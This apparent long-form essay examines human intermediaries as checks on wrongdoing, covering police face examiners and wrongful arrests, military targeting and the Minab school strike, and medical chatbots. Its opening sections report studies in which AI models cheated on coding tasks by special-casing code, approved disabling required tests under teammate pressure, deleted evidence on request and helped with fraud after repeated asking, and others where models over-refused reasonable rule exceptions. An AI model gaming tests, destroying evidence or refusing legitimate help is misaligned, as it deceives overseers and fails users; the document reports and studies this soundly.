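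Users can also keep asking. Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper* describes a test in which 13 models received requests ranging from innocent curiosity to academic fraud. GPT-5 refused or redirected every request when asked only once. But when the user followed up with simple replies such as "can you tell me more", every model eventually helped with at least some of the requests. A human intermediary might become more suspicious by the third request and could still remember the client a month later.

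Developers can change a model's behaviour quickly, at least on a narrow test. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave 44 model versions coding tasks and counted how often they cheated, mostly by writing a special case into the code. Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, cheated in 80% of its runs, and Claude Opus 5, released a month later, cheated in 1.7%. The three Claude models released in September and October never cheated. Unlike in the die-roll task, nobody had asked the models to cheat, and a model that doesn't cheat unprompted may still agree to cheat when asked.

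A model's answers about a dilemma are also poor evidence of what it will do. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), GPT-5.6 never endorsed a shortcut when it answered questions about dilemmas, but it cheated in 86% of coding tasks that had no honest solution.

Refusals can also be mistaken. Pattison (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, asked models for help getting around rules that were unjust or absurd, or that had justified exceptions. They often refused. In 57.5% of cases, the models engaged with the reason the rule might not deserve obedience but still declined to help. A good clerk would sometimes find a way around such a rule, so training a model to refuse more often is not always an improvement.

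### Whether needing other people restrains power

The experiments bear on an argument about political power. In the sixteenth century, the French writer Étienne de La Boétie argued that a tyrant has only the power other people give him and would fall if they stopped serving him. Applied to any large abuse, the argument has three premises: the person in charge needs many others, such as soldiers, clerks and engineers, to carry it out; some of them will refuse if the orders are bad enough; and enough refusals will stop the plan or discourage the leader from trying it. If machines can do the work and are less likely to refuse, the leader no longer needs those people and the restraint disappears.

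Its defenders can point to coups that failed because people would not cooperate. When rebel troops took Berlin in March 1920 and Wolfgang Kapp declared himself chancellor, civil servants refused his orders, the central bank would not give him money, and workers went on strike. Kapp gave up within days. In August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. Both plots had other weaknesses, and these examples leave out coups that succeeded.

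But people often obey. Almost two thirds of the participants in Milgram's original experiment gave a stranger what they believed was the strongest shock because a man in a lab coat told them to. In July 1942, the commander of a German police battalion offered to excuse men who did not feel up to shooting the Jews of Józefów in Poland. According to the historian Christopher Browning, only about a dozen of some 500 men accepted at first.

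This reply seriously weakens the second premise, but the argument does not need most people to refuse. If a plan needs five particular people and each has a 42% chance of going along, the chance that all five do is only about 1.3%. At the same 42%, a client who needed only one willing person out of five had a 93% chance of success. So the restraint is strong where each person is hard to replace, as with the only official who can release the money, and weak where the leader can dismiss and replace anyone who objects.

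These figures assume that people decide independently, but people influence one another. In one version of Milgram's experiment, only about 10% of participants went on to give the maximum shock after seeing two others refuse. The first person to refuse or obey can therefore affect the outcome by much more than their own decision.

Support from more teammates can also make an AI model more likely to approve cheating. Wu and colleagues had teammates ask AI models to approve switching off a required software test. Claude Opus 5.5 approved in 22% of runs when one teammate asked, and in 43–48% when four or more backed the request. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon never approved.

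Copies of one model also tend to make the same choice. In Rivasseau's test, 11 of the 16 models either deleted evidence in all ten runs or refused in all ten. If a company replaced ten clerks with ten copies of one of these models, it would have closer to one decision-maker than ten. Ten copies of GPT-5.2 might all refuse, which could restrain the company more than ten people would. But the chief executive could then switch to Mistral Large, which deleted the evidence in every run, without having to persuade anyone.

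## Face examiners in police facial recognition

Face examiners check the results when police search a database for a suspect's face. Unlike the human agents in the cheating experiments, who could see which instructions were dishonest, examiners often can't tell which matches are wrong. Two strangers can look alike in a blurry photo, and search software is very good at finding such pairs.

### From camera image to lead

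A search starts with a probe photo, a picture of the unknown person that often comes from a security camera. Somebody picks the frame and crops it. Clare Garvie reported in 2023 in the magazine of NACDL, an association of American defence lawyers, that officers have also pasted another person's eyes over a suspect's closed ones, and that New York police have searched with photos of celebrities instead of the suspect.

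The software turns the face into a template, a mathematical description of its features, and compares it with those of every photo in a database. Each comparison produces a similarity score, and the photos with the highest scores form a ranked candidate list. *Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King* (2023) warns that even the top candidate may be the wrong person, and that a score does not directly measure how confident anyone should be in a match.

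An examiner then compares the probe with the candidates one at a time. In the *Videotaped deposition of Jennifer Coulson* (2023), an examiner with the Michigan State Police describes checking the corners of the eyes, the parts of the nose, the borders of the lips, the ears, facial hair and any tattoos. She had taken courses in facial comparison from the FBI and a private company. According to Garvie, most places require no training or certificate for this work. The photos may come with arrest records, which can sway the examiner's choice.

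If one candidate seems to fit, the examiner sends the name to the detective as an investigative lead. A lead is supposed to be a tip, and the detective has to find other evidence before arresting anyone. Coulson was strict about this distinction, and when a lawyer asked about the search that had "identified" his client, she replied that she would not use that word.

### Why the list contains a lookalike

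Some systems show only candidates above a minimum score, but Michigan's returned either 243 candidates from each algorithm or none. If the person in the probe photo is not in the database, every candidate is wrong, but the list looks the same as one that includes the right person. A high minimum score would remove many of these wrong candidates, but also some correct matches, especially when the photo is poor.

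A bigger database is more likely to include the right person, but it also contains more people who look like them. Michigan's 49 million photos probably include a close lookalike for almost anybody.

Coulson testified that she usually finds the person in the top 25 candidates when the probe photo is clear, and that she typically looks at up to 150 when it is worse. With a poor photo, she therefore has to compare fewer features across more strangers. If a hypothetical examiner wrongly accepts one lookalike in 100 and the right person is not on the list, the chance of accepting at least one stranger is about 22% after 25 candidates and 78% after 150, assuming each decision is independent.

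She also writes up a comparison only when it produces a lead. Her reports leave out the lookalikes she rejected, so nobody can work out her interception rate from them.

### Tests of people and algorithms

*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) measured how well people judge the lists of possible matches that such software produces, using real Australian passport photos. Each list showed a passport applicant's photo above eight similar faces that the software had picked from more than a million photos. In half the lists, one of the eight was an older photo of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to pick it out or answer that the applicant was not there.

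The 24 passport officers, who used this software in their daily work, were right 48.1% of the time, about the same as the 48 untrained participants, mostly students, at 47.6%. Answering "not there" to every list would have scored 50% but would have caught no fraudsters. Seven specialist examiners did much better, at 69.1%. Years in the job made no difference within either group of staff, and individual officers' scores ranged from 20% to 85%.

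The examiners missed the right person about as often as the other groups did, but they were less likely to pick a wrong one. When the applicant was not on the list, their error rate was about 25 percentage points lower. Avoiding wrong picks is the more important skill in police work, because a wrong pick may put an innocent person in jail, while a miss may leave a crime unsolved. However, there were only seven examiners, and 18 seconds is much less time than an examiner would want for eight faces.

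UNSW's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018) describes a test in which Jonathon Phillips of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and his colleagues gave 184 people and four algorithms 20 difficult pairs of photos. The people rated each pair from −3 (different people) to +3 (the same person). The professionals had three months, while the students worked under a time limit.

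The table shows the median score for each group. The score is the chance that a random pair showing one person gets a higher rating than a random pair showing two people, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Who judged the pairs | Median score |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.68 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 0.76 |
| Super-recognisers (people with a natural gift for faces) | 0.83 |
| Face reviewers, who make quicker checks, such as on visa applications | 0.87 |
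| Face examiners | 0.93 |
| Best algorithm, from 2017 | 0.96 |
| One examiner combined with the best algorithm | 1.0 |

The oldest algorithm, from 2015, did only about as well as the students. Combining an examiner's rating with the best algorithm's worked better than combining two examiners' ratings, presumably because people and software make different mistakes.

Police searches don't get the full benefit of this. The examiner and the algorithm in the study judged each pair separately, but in a police search the software chooses which faces the examiner sees and may also influence how the examiner judges them. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* found that people shown a wrong label from the machine on a pair of faces generally did worse than people shown no label, a form of automation bias.

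Later tests of people have mostly compared examiners with super-recognisers. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, seven super-recognisers scored 76% on the passport lists, compared with 69% for examiners and 46% for students. With so few people, the gap between super-recognisers and examiners could easily be due to chance. Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022) found in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers* that examiners used the whole rating scale and agreed with each other more, while super-recognisers tended to give very confident answers. An examiner who admits to being unsure may be more useful to a detective deciding how hard to look for other evidence.

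Facial recognition algorithms have improved far more than people have. The best error rate in NIST's tests fell from 4% in 2013 to 0.2% in 2018, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition 20 times more accurate with advances in convolutional neural networks*. The Federation of American Scientists' 2026 report, *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, puts errors at about one in 1,000 under good conditions. It says accuracy is much lower on surveillance images, and many algorithms still make more errors on women and Black people. It also says human reviewers may not be able to correct these problems, because software is often more accurate than people and tends to fail on cases that people also find hard.

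A better algorithm will more often put the right person at the top of the list. But if that person is not in the database, it may return a stranger who is easier to mistake for them.

### Robert Williams and the stolen watches

In October 2018, a man in a baseball cap stole five watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. The store's security contractor gave the police three still images, all badly lit and taken from an angle. Detroit police had their own search system but passed the images to the state police, where Coulson ran the search in March 2019.

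King, whom Williams's lawyers hired as an expert, reconstructed the search from the agencies' records and testimony. Two algorithms searched Michigan's photos, and a separate search of an FBI database produced no candidates. Only one of the Michigan algorithms listed Williams, ranking him ninth based on the photo from an expired driving licence. Neither algorithm returned his current licence photo, which was in the same database.

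Coulson picked the expired photo as a possible match. She rated the probe photo as poor and recorded that eight features were not visible, including the hairline, ears, eyebrows and jaw. Her supervisor received the comparison at noon and approved it at 12:04.

The trained examiner's check failed here, as it did on almost a third of White's lists. But Coulson had written down good reasons to doubt the lead, and the state police form carried a warning in capital letters that the lead was not a positive identification. The people who relied on it added very little checking of their own. Nobody in Detroit's intelligence unit compared the photos before forwarding the lead to the detective. Police then showed six photos, including Williams's, to an employee of the security contractor who had seen the thief only in the same video, and she picked Williams.

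This repeated the same comparison with the same poor images, though it looked like a second, independent identification. ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, a summary by the group that represented Williams, alleges that the detective's warrant application left out facts that would have shown the magistrate how weak both steps were.

In January 2020, police arrested Williams outside his home in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. Four days after the arrest, the detective concluded that he was not the man in the video. PBS's *Detroit police challenged over face recognition flaws* reports that the prosecutor's office later apologised.

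### Leads that travel between agencies

The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office in Florida runs a face search system for other police departments. By 2016, more than 240 agencies were searching it about 8,000 times a month, according to Garvie's article for NACDL. Police in Jacksonville Beach obtained a warrant for Robert Dillon after the system ranked him as the most similar candidate, and officers arrested him in August 2024. He is suing several agencies, according to ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement* (2026).

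According to Biometric Update's *US police facial recognition pioneer blames user error for wrongful arrest*, the sheriff's office argues in its reply to the lawsuit that the Jacksonville Beach officer was wrong to find probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest, and is solely liable. The office also says that search results are never "matches", that its agreement required officers to be trained before they used the system, and that the arrest came from "a people problem".

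The article does not mention anyone with an examiner's training at either agency comparing the two faces. An office that supplies the software and a training course but leaves the comparison to the user has moved to direct access and can no longer stop a bad lead itself, even if the sheriff is right about who is liable.

A lead can also lose its warnings as investigators pass it on. Yu and Wessler of the ACLU describe the arrest of Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma. A bank investigator emailed a picture of a fraud suspect to a national list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a facial recognition search and sent back Williams's name. The bank investigator told police in one Maryland county that facial recognition had produced the name, but not who had run the search or how. Police in two other counties heard only that someone had "recognized" her. Detectives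 compared the photos themselves, thought they looked similar, and obtained warrants. Williams spent six months in jail over crimes in a state she had never visited.

Yu and Wessler list 14 people whom US police wrongly arrested after a false match. A Kentucky case not on their list brings the total to at least 15. In November 2026, a federal judge there refused to dismiss a lawsuit against a detective accused of relying on a match alone. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The suit has not yet been tried or settled, but other detectives now have a personal reason to look for evidence beyond a match.

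### Warnings and harder rules

Most departments already tell officers that a match is only a lead. Wessler (2024), in *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests*, argues that this warning doesn't prevent wrongful arrests. Some officers ignore it. Police in Louisiana obtained a warrant on a match alone, although their agency had promised further research in its contract with the software company. As a result, a man from Georgia who had never been to Louisiana spent nearly a week in jail.

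Other officers follow the warning but make things worse by putting the candidate's photo in a lineup with five "filler" photos and showing it to a witness. The software chose the candidate for resembling the suspect, and nobody chose the fillers as carefully, so the witness is likely to pick the candidate whether or not he committed the crime. Yu and Wessler count at least seven wrongful arrests involving such lineups.

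As with Citigroup's pop-up warnings, we can't tell from the known failures how often a warning works. Wessler's argument about lineups is stronger because it doesn't depend on how often officers are careless. A careful officer who follows the instruction to investigate further can still end up with a second piece of evidence that isn't independent of the first. Wessler concludes that police should not have the technology, and more than 20 US jurisdictions have banned them from using it.

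Detroit kept using facial recognition under new rules. Its 2019 policy limited searches to violent crimes and home invasions, and warned in capitals that a result was not a positive identification. In February 2023, Detroit police still arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking after a false match and a lineup.

The city's 2024 settlement with Williams bars officers from holding a lineup based solely on a facial recognition lead, or seeking an arrest warrant with only a lead and a lineup. They need independent evidence that links the person to the crime. ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition* adds that examiners must tell detectives, courts and lawyers about anything that made a search less reliable. Under that rule, the magistrate would have seen Coulson's notes on the hidden features. The settlement also requires training, and an audit of cases since 2017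 in which police used the technology to obtain a warrant.

Detroit police ran 136 facial recognition searches in 2021, 100 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. Only one of the nine produced a lead. The Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025) reports no searches that broke policy between January and mid-September 2025. Yu and Wessler's list has no Detroit arrest after Woodruff's, though such cases can take years to become public.

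Any drop in risk is probably due mainly to police running fewer searches. Nine searches are too few to show whether examiners or detectives have become better at catching false matches. A member of the city's police oversight board told BridgeDetroit she was glad the technology was reserved "for the last resort".

Some of the unused searches might have solved crimes. The Federation of American Scientists reports that New York police made 2,878 arrests with the help of facial recognition in its first five years, and that police in New Delhi used it to identify almost 3,000 missing children. Not every arrest leads to a conviction, and nobody knows how many of these cases police would have solved anyway. The few known wrongful arrests are also a poor guide to how often the technology fails, and Detroit has not published an estimate of how many cases went unsolved because of the unused searches.

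### Matches on the spot

A search by an examiner takes hours or days. In Williams's case, the state police received the request on a Friday and returned the lead the following Monday. Some officers now get results while the person they want to identify is standing in front of them.

In September 2023, the Peppermill casino's facial recognition software in Reno, Nevada, flagged Jason Killinger as a "100%" match for a man the casino had banned for falling asleep on the property. Casino security stopped Killinger and called the police. Officer Richard Jager looked at the pictures and found the two men "strikingly similar", according to body camera footage described in Our Town Reno's *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability*.

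No face examiner took part, but Jager had better evidence than most examiners see. Killinger was carrying several forms of identification, including a driving licence with his photo and a different name from the banned man's. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that Jager phoned his sergeant about the contradiction. The sergeant told him to make the arrest so that they could check Killinger's fingerprints, which was a good check but came after the arrest. Jager suspected that Killinger had an accomplice at the state's motor vehicle department.

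Jager later testified that the match had needed corroboration and that he had none. Reno's police had no policy on facial recognition, and Jager said they customarily accepted matches from reputable businesses. The casino has settled with Killinger. Killinger's case against the city was still ongoing in October 2026, and Burt (2026), in *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*, identifies officer training as the central question.

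Phone apps give officers this kind of direct access on the street. London's Metropolitan Police are testing one that lets an officer photograph someone and search for the face among police images. US immigration officers use an app, Mobile Fortify, that compares a face with government photos and returns a possible identity. In both cases, the officer who wants the answer also runs the search and judges the result.

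The police have a reasonable argument for these apps. An officer who can identify someone in a minute doesn't have to take them to a station, and a quick search can clear people as well as incriminate them. The photo is also usually far better than a frame from a shop camera, because the person is close by and may be looking at the phone. Modern algorithms do best with photos like this.

When officers scan many people, few of whom are wanted, even very accurate software can produce as many false alerts as correct ones. Suppose they scan 10,000 people, ten of whom are wanted, and the app recognises all ten but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. It would produce ten correct alerts and about ten false ones, so an officer who trusted every alert would be wrong about half the time.

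Somebody therefore has to sort the true alerts from the false ones. The officer can compare the person with the photo on the screen, ask questions, look at documents and call a supervisor. Jager did all of this in Reno and still arrested the wrong man. Immigration officers may have less reason to check a match. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said in 2025 that officials had called a Mobile Fortify match definitive and had said an officer could disregard a birth certificate that contradicted it. The Federation of American Scientists warns that a wrong match could lead immigration officers to detain or deport a US citizen.

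A phone could also send both pictures to a trained examiner before an arrest. This would not have to take long, since the supervisor in Michigan took only four minutes, though they approved the wrong man. The examiner would be a better check if they judged the faces without knowing the app's score, as in Phillips's study, and if a contradictory identity document outweighed both the app's match and the examiner's judgment.

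## Intelligence analysts in military targeting

Nobody can undo a missile strike on the wrong building, so armed forces review a target several times before they fire. Intelligence analysts do much of this review, and software has made the surrounding steps much faster.

### How a building becomes a target

The details vary, but the US military's review of a proposed target covers roughly the following questions.

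| Check | Question | Who answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | What is this place, and do enemy forces use it? | Analysts |
| Age of the intelligence | Is this still true? | Analysts |
| No-strike list | Is it a school, hospital or other place that forces should not normally attack? | Analysts and civilian-harm staff |
| Estimate of civilian harm | How many civilians would this weapon probably kill or injure here? | Analysts and weapons specialists |
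| Legal advice | Would the strike be lawful? | Military lawyers |
| Decision | Should we strike? | Commander |

The lawyers apply the law of war. The Department of War (2026), as the US Defense Department now calls itself, lists the law's main duties as distinction (attacking only military targets), proportionality (not causing civilian harm excessive in relation to the military gain) and taking feasible precautions to protect civilians.

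Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes how the military handles deliberate targets, which planners select well in advance. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, keeps a target list that the military has built over decades, and military lawyers examine it. In the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, reviewers look at each target again. If something seems odd, they can ask for software that compares satellite images pixel by pixel. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that commanders can also order target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the underlying intelligence.

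These checks depend heavily on each other. If analysts have recorded a school as a naval building, the estimate of civilian harm will leave out the pupils, and the lawyer will advise and the commander will decide as if the target were a naval building. The error will probably go uncaught unless somebody has put the school on the no-strike list or re-examines the site.

### What Maven speeds up

The US military's main targeting software is the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes how Maven combines satellite images and other sensor data in one program and highlights objects for analysts to review. Maven then passes a proposed target from the analysts to the commander, on to a unit that can fire, and back to analysts who assess the damage. Without Maven,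 staff do much of this by hand, which is slow and creates opportunities for error.

According to Albergotti, Maven cuts planning from hours or days to minutes, and can suggest targets and help staff rank them. It uses language models such as Anthropic's Claude to summarise documents. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that in Iran, Maven also identified the unit best placed to strike each target and proposed routes and munitions.

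Most of this speeds up the work around the analyst's judgement. Passing a file along faster doesn't help anyone decide whether a new wall means that part of a military base has become a school. Computer vision can point out the wall, but Maven identified only about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon figures first reported in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times. Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The software may have improved a lot since then.

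The people who run Maven have also caught some of its failures. Soldiers told Probasco's team that they had noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed, and had worked with its developers to improve it. Some operators switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy drop.

### Twenty people instead of 2,000

The Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed its version of Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Probasco reports that the corps's targeting cell, with roughly 20 people, matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. Many regard the Iraq cell as the most efficient in US military history.

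The comparison measures efficiency, which is also how the corps's commander judged the project. It gives no error rate for either cell, so we can't tell whether 20 people stopped as many bad targets as 2,000 did. The settings were also very different. The Iraq cell worked in a real war, while the exercises began with simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets, where no civilians could have moved in since the last satellite photo.

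Probasco does not break down the 2,000 jobs either. If most of these people were copying coordinates and chasing approvals, software could replace them without weakening any check. If several hundred were examining images, losing them might be serious. The figure of 20 also excludes many people the cell relied on, including engineers from at least 21 companies and the analysts elsewhere who maintain target lists.

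Army leaders hope to use Maven to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, each choosing or dismissing a target. If 20 people shared these decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. That may be enough to dismiss an obvious decoy, or to decide when software has already laid out the old and new images side by side. It is not enough for an analyst to notice a gap in the file, search for the missing information and ask a colleague about it.

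### The strike on the school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, a US missile strike hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Iranian state media said that 168 children and 14 adults died, according to CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026). Albergotti reports more than 150 deaths, Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reports about 180, and The Decoder cites an estimate of 120 children.

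The attack was part of a fast campaign. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and 13,000 within a month.

The Decoder, drawing on a Los Angeles Times investigation, traces the mistake to 2019. The US had classified the site as an Iranian naval facility. An analyst noticed that it had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool was not connected to the official target database. Other staff later reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement is years late.

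In 2026, Central Command officers used outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data to produce the coordinates for a strike that hit an Iranian elementary school, according to Daily Sabah's *US probe finds American forces behind strike on Iranian elementary school* (2026). Plenty of newer evidence was available by then. Albergotti writes that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and that the school appeared in Iranian business listings.

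Senior commanders may also have bypassed database warnings that intelligence on targets in Iran was out of date, according to a CNN report that Press TV relays in *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026). Press TV is an Iranian state broadcaster, so the claim's reliability depends on CNN's unnamed sources.

Accounts of AI's role conflict. In March, Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts. They said the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, while this site had probably been on a list for years. According to Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, Bloomberg reported in September that officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review blamed outdated imagery, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI. Erfan's headline overstates this by naming only AI. The two accounts can both be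 right, since analysts could have left the bad entry in the database and commanders could then have relied on software when somebody should have checked the entry.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to a Next Web report that month. These replies settle little, because little evidence of any kind is public and a human who makes the final decision from an outdated file can still destroy a school. Amodei's answer suggests that a company whose model is part of a military system may be unable to find out what the model did there, let alone check it.

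The Pentagon had not published its findings by November 26, almost nine months after the strike. CNN reports that investigators submitted them to Central Command in April. A US official told CNN that the case then needed further study because the failures went back years and involved many possible missteps. In July, Democratic senators demanded that the government disclose the findings within a week (Stewart and Ali, 2026: *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

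CNN's sources also said that military leaders had not ordered the last stage of a standard damage assessment, in which analysts review all the available imagery and intelligence. The US official replied that the independent investigation took the place of that stage. According to the sources, Central Command let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews, although commanders who were still launching strikes could have used it to avoid mistakes.

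### Civilian-harm staff cut before the war

A year before the strike, the Pentagon began losing many of the people whose job was to prevent this kind of mistake. They worked under a 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm, which paid for specialists, training and a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. The Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026) says the center had about 40 staff in January 2025 and 9 by the end of September.

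The Department of Defense attributes the cuts to a change in priorities and resources. Automation was not the reason. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General (2026) found that officials had proposed shrinking or eliminating the program in February 2025, and that parts of the military started dismantling it even though the defense secretary had not announced a decision.

The Army also stopped funding instructors for red teams, independent groups that challenge a plan before anyone carries it out. Under the 2022 plan, one of the teams' jobs was to prevent mistaken identification of targets. Central Command had previously included red-team analysts, and others who study where civilians live and work, in its targeting process for strikes in Yemen. Neither report gives the number of bad targets these analysts caught.

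Wes Bryant, the center's former chief of civilian harm assessments, told The Intercept (2026) that it had been "a shell on paper" since March 2025. A former Pentagon employee told TribLive that the no-strike list was known to be out of date before the cuts, and that work on updating it then stopped. Central Command denied reports that it had only one person working on civilian harm, but would not give details. The Pentagon told Stars and Stripes (2026) that it remained committed to minimising civilian harm and meeting its legal requirements.

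The program was unfinished and had problems even before the cuts. The inspector general found that many offices struggled to hire qualified people, and that the committee in charge did not name the offices responsible for each task until December 2024.

### Too few analysts, too little time, or overruled

These explanations for the strike call for different remedies. Hiring more analysts would not help much if commanders ignored them, and giving analysts the power to stop a strike would not help if they had no time to look at the target.

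The public record clearly supports the claim that there were too few people. It documents the cuts to civilian-harm staff, and the officials Bloomberg cited listed staff cuts among the causes. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's AI program Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades, and that he could barely find people for these jobs in 2017. But the record can't establish that a larger staff would have saved the school. An analyst noticed the change in 2019, six years before the cuts, but the information did not reach the target database.

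Lack of time is plausible but harder to establish. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* cites a Washington Post report that there may have been too many potential targets for Central Command's analysts to handle, and that planners had added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the war. *AI at war in Iran* (2026), from the think tank RUSI, quotes its specialist Noah Sylvia as saying that commanders faced pressure to create targets more quickly.

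A thousand strikes in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but analysts could review deliberate targets for years beforehand. Time for the last review was more limited. If it took one analyst an hour per target, reviewing 1,000 targets would keep about 42 analysts busy for 12 hours a day for two days. The military has not said how many reviewers it had or how long anyone spent on Minab. Lack of time can't explain why the entry stayed wrong between 2019 and 2026.

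The evidence that commanders overruled analysts is the weakest. CNN's report concerns warnings in a database, and the published accounts don't describe an analyst who objected to this target and was overruled. If a large share of old entries carried the same warning, commanders may have clicked past it, as Citigroup's trader did with hundreds of pop-ups. Willingness to refuse orders would not have been enough either, because an analyst can't refuse to approve a strike on a school without knowing that it is a school.

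In the best-documented failure, an analyst caught the error, had time to write it down, and as far as we know met no opposition, so none of the explanations above fits. The note was in a system that the people choosing targets did not use. Reporting a problem protects the next user only if the report reaches the record that user relies on. Connecting the two databases might have done more to protect the school in Minab than having another reviewer check the old entry.

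### The case that speed can protect civilians

Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can take in far more information than human reviewers, and a closer look at satellite images or an internet search could have revealed the school. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to check every target against public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. Software could do this for thousands of targets every night, which no team of analysts could do by hand.

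This check would have false alarms, since maps contain mistakes and an enemy could list a missile depot as a kindergarten. But a false alarm usually takes up only some of an analyst's time, while a miss can lead to the deaths of a classroom of children. The military should therefore tolerate far more false alarms in this check than a hospital or a brokerage would in theirs.

Some evidence suggests that AI can speed up work to protect civilians as well as targeting. The Civilian Protection Center added a layer of data about civilians to Maven and built an AI assistant to help staff analyse such data. According to the Department of War, the assistant cut the time staff needed to validate information about civilians by 97% in a 2025 Scarlet Dragon exercise. The department gives no error rate, which is also missing from the comparison between 20 people and 2,000.

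Whether civilians benefit also depends on how commanders use the time they save. They could have analysts re-examine old entries, or they could strike more targets. Suppose better software cuts the share of mistaken targets from 2% to 1%. A force that strikes 1,000 targets would then make 10 mistakes instead of 20, but if the faster process led it to strike 4,000, it would make 40.

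## Clinicians between patients and medical chatbots

Patients who ask a chatbot about their symptoms may leave out the one that matters most, or overlook the right answer among several wrong ones. Clinicians deal with both problems every day by asking questions and then telling the patient what to do. When patients use a chatbot without a clinician, the software has to do this work or it doesn't get done. There is also nobody who can hold up a patient's decision to stay at home, the way a hospital pharmacist can hold up a doctor's order.

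### A trial with 1,298 people

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about their symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including a common cold and bleeding on the brain, and agreed on the right level of care for each. The five options ranged from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could plausibly explain each scenario.

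The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to one of four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Participants imagined they had the symptoms, chose a level of care and named the conditions they had considered. An answer counted as correct if at least one of these conditions was on the doctors' list.

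The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User named one afterwards | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
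| User chose the right level of care | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition. People who used a search engine named one more than 40% of the time, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. All four groups were about equally good at choosing a level of care. They chose correctly about 43% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and tended to underestimate how serious the problem was.

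### Where the right answers went

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 95 of 100 cases. In conversations with users, they mentioned one in only about 69 of 100, and the users then named one in fewer than 35. So about 26 right answers per 100 were lost before the model replied, and at least 34 more were lost between the model's reply and the user's answer.

To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out important information, and only seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later. One user asked about gallstone pain without saying where it was, how bad it was or how often it came.

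Two users given a scenario about bleeding on the brain both told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One added that the headache had started suddenly, and GPT-4o correctly recommended emergency care. It told the other to lie down in a dark room, which could be fatal.

The models made mistakes of their own too. One recommended both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

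Users were also poor at choosing among a model's suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Users named an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking from the model's suggestions at random. One user trusted the answer because the AI "seemed pretty confident".

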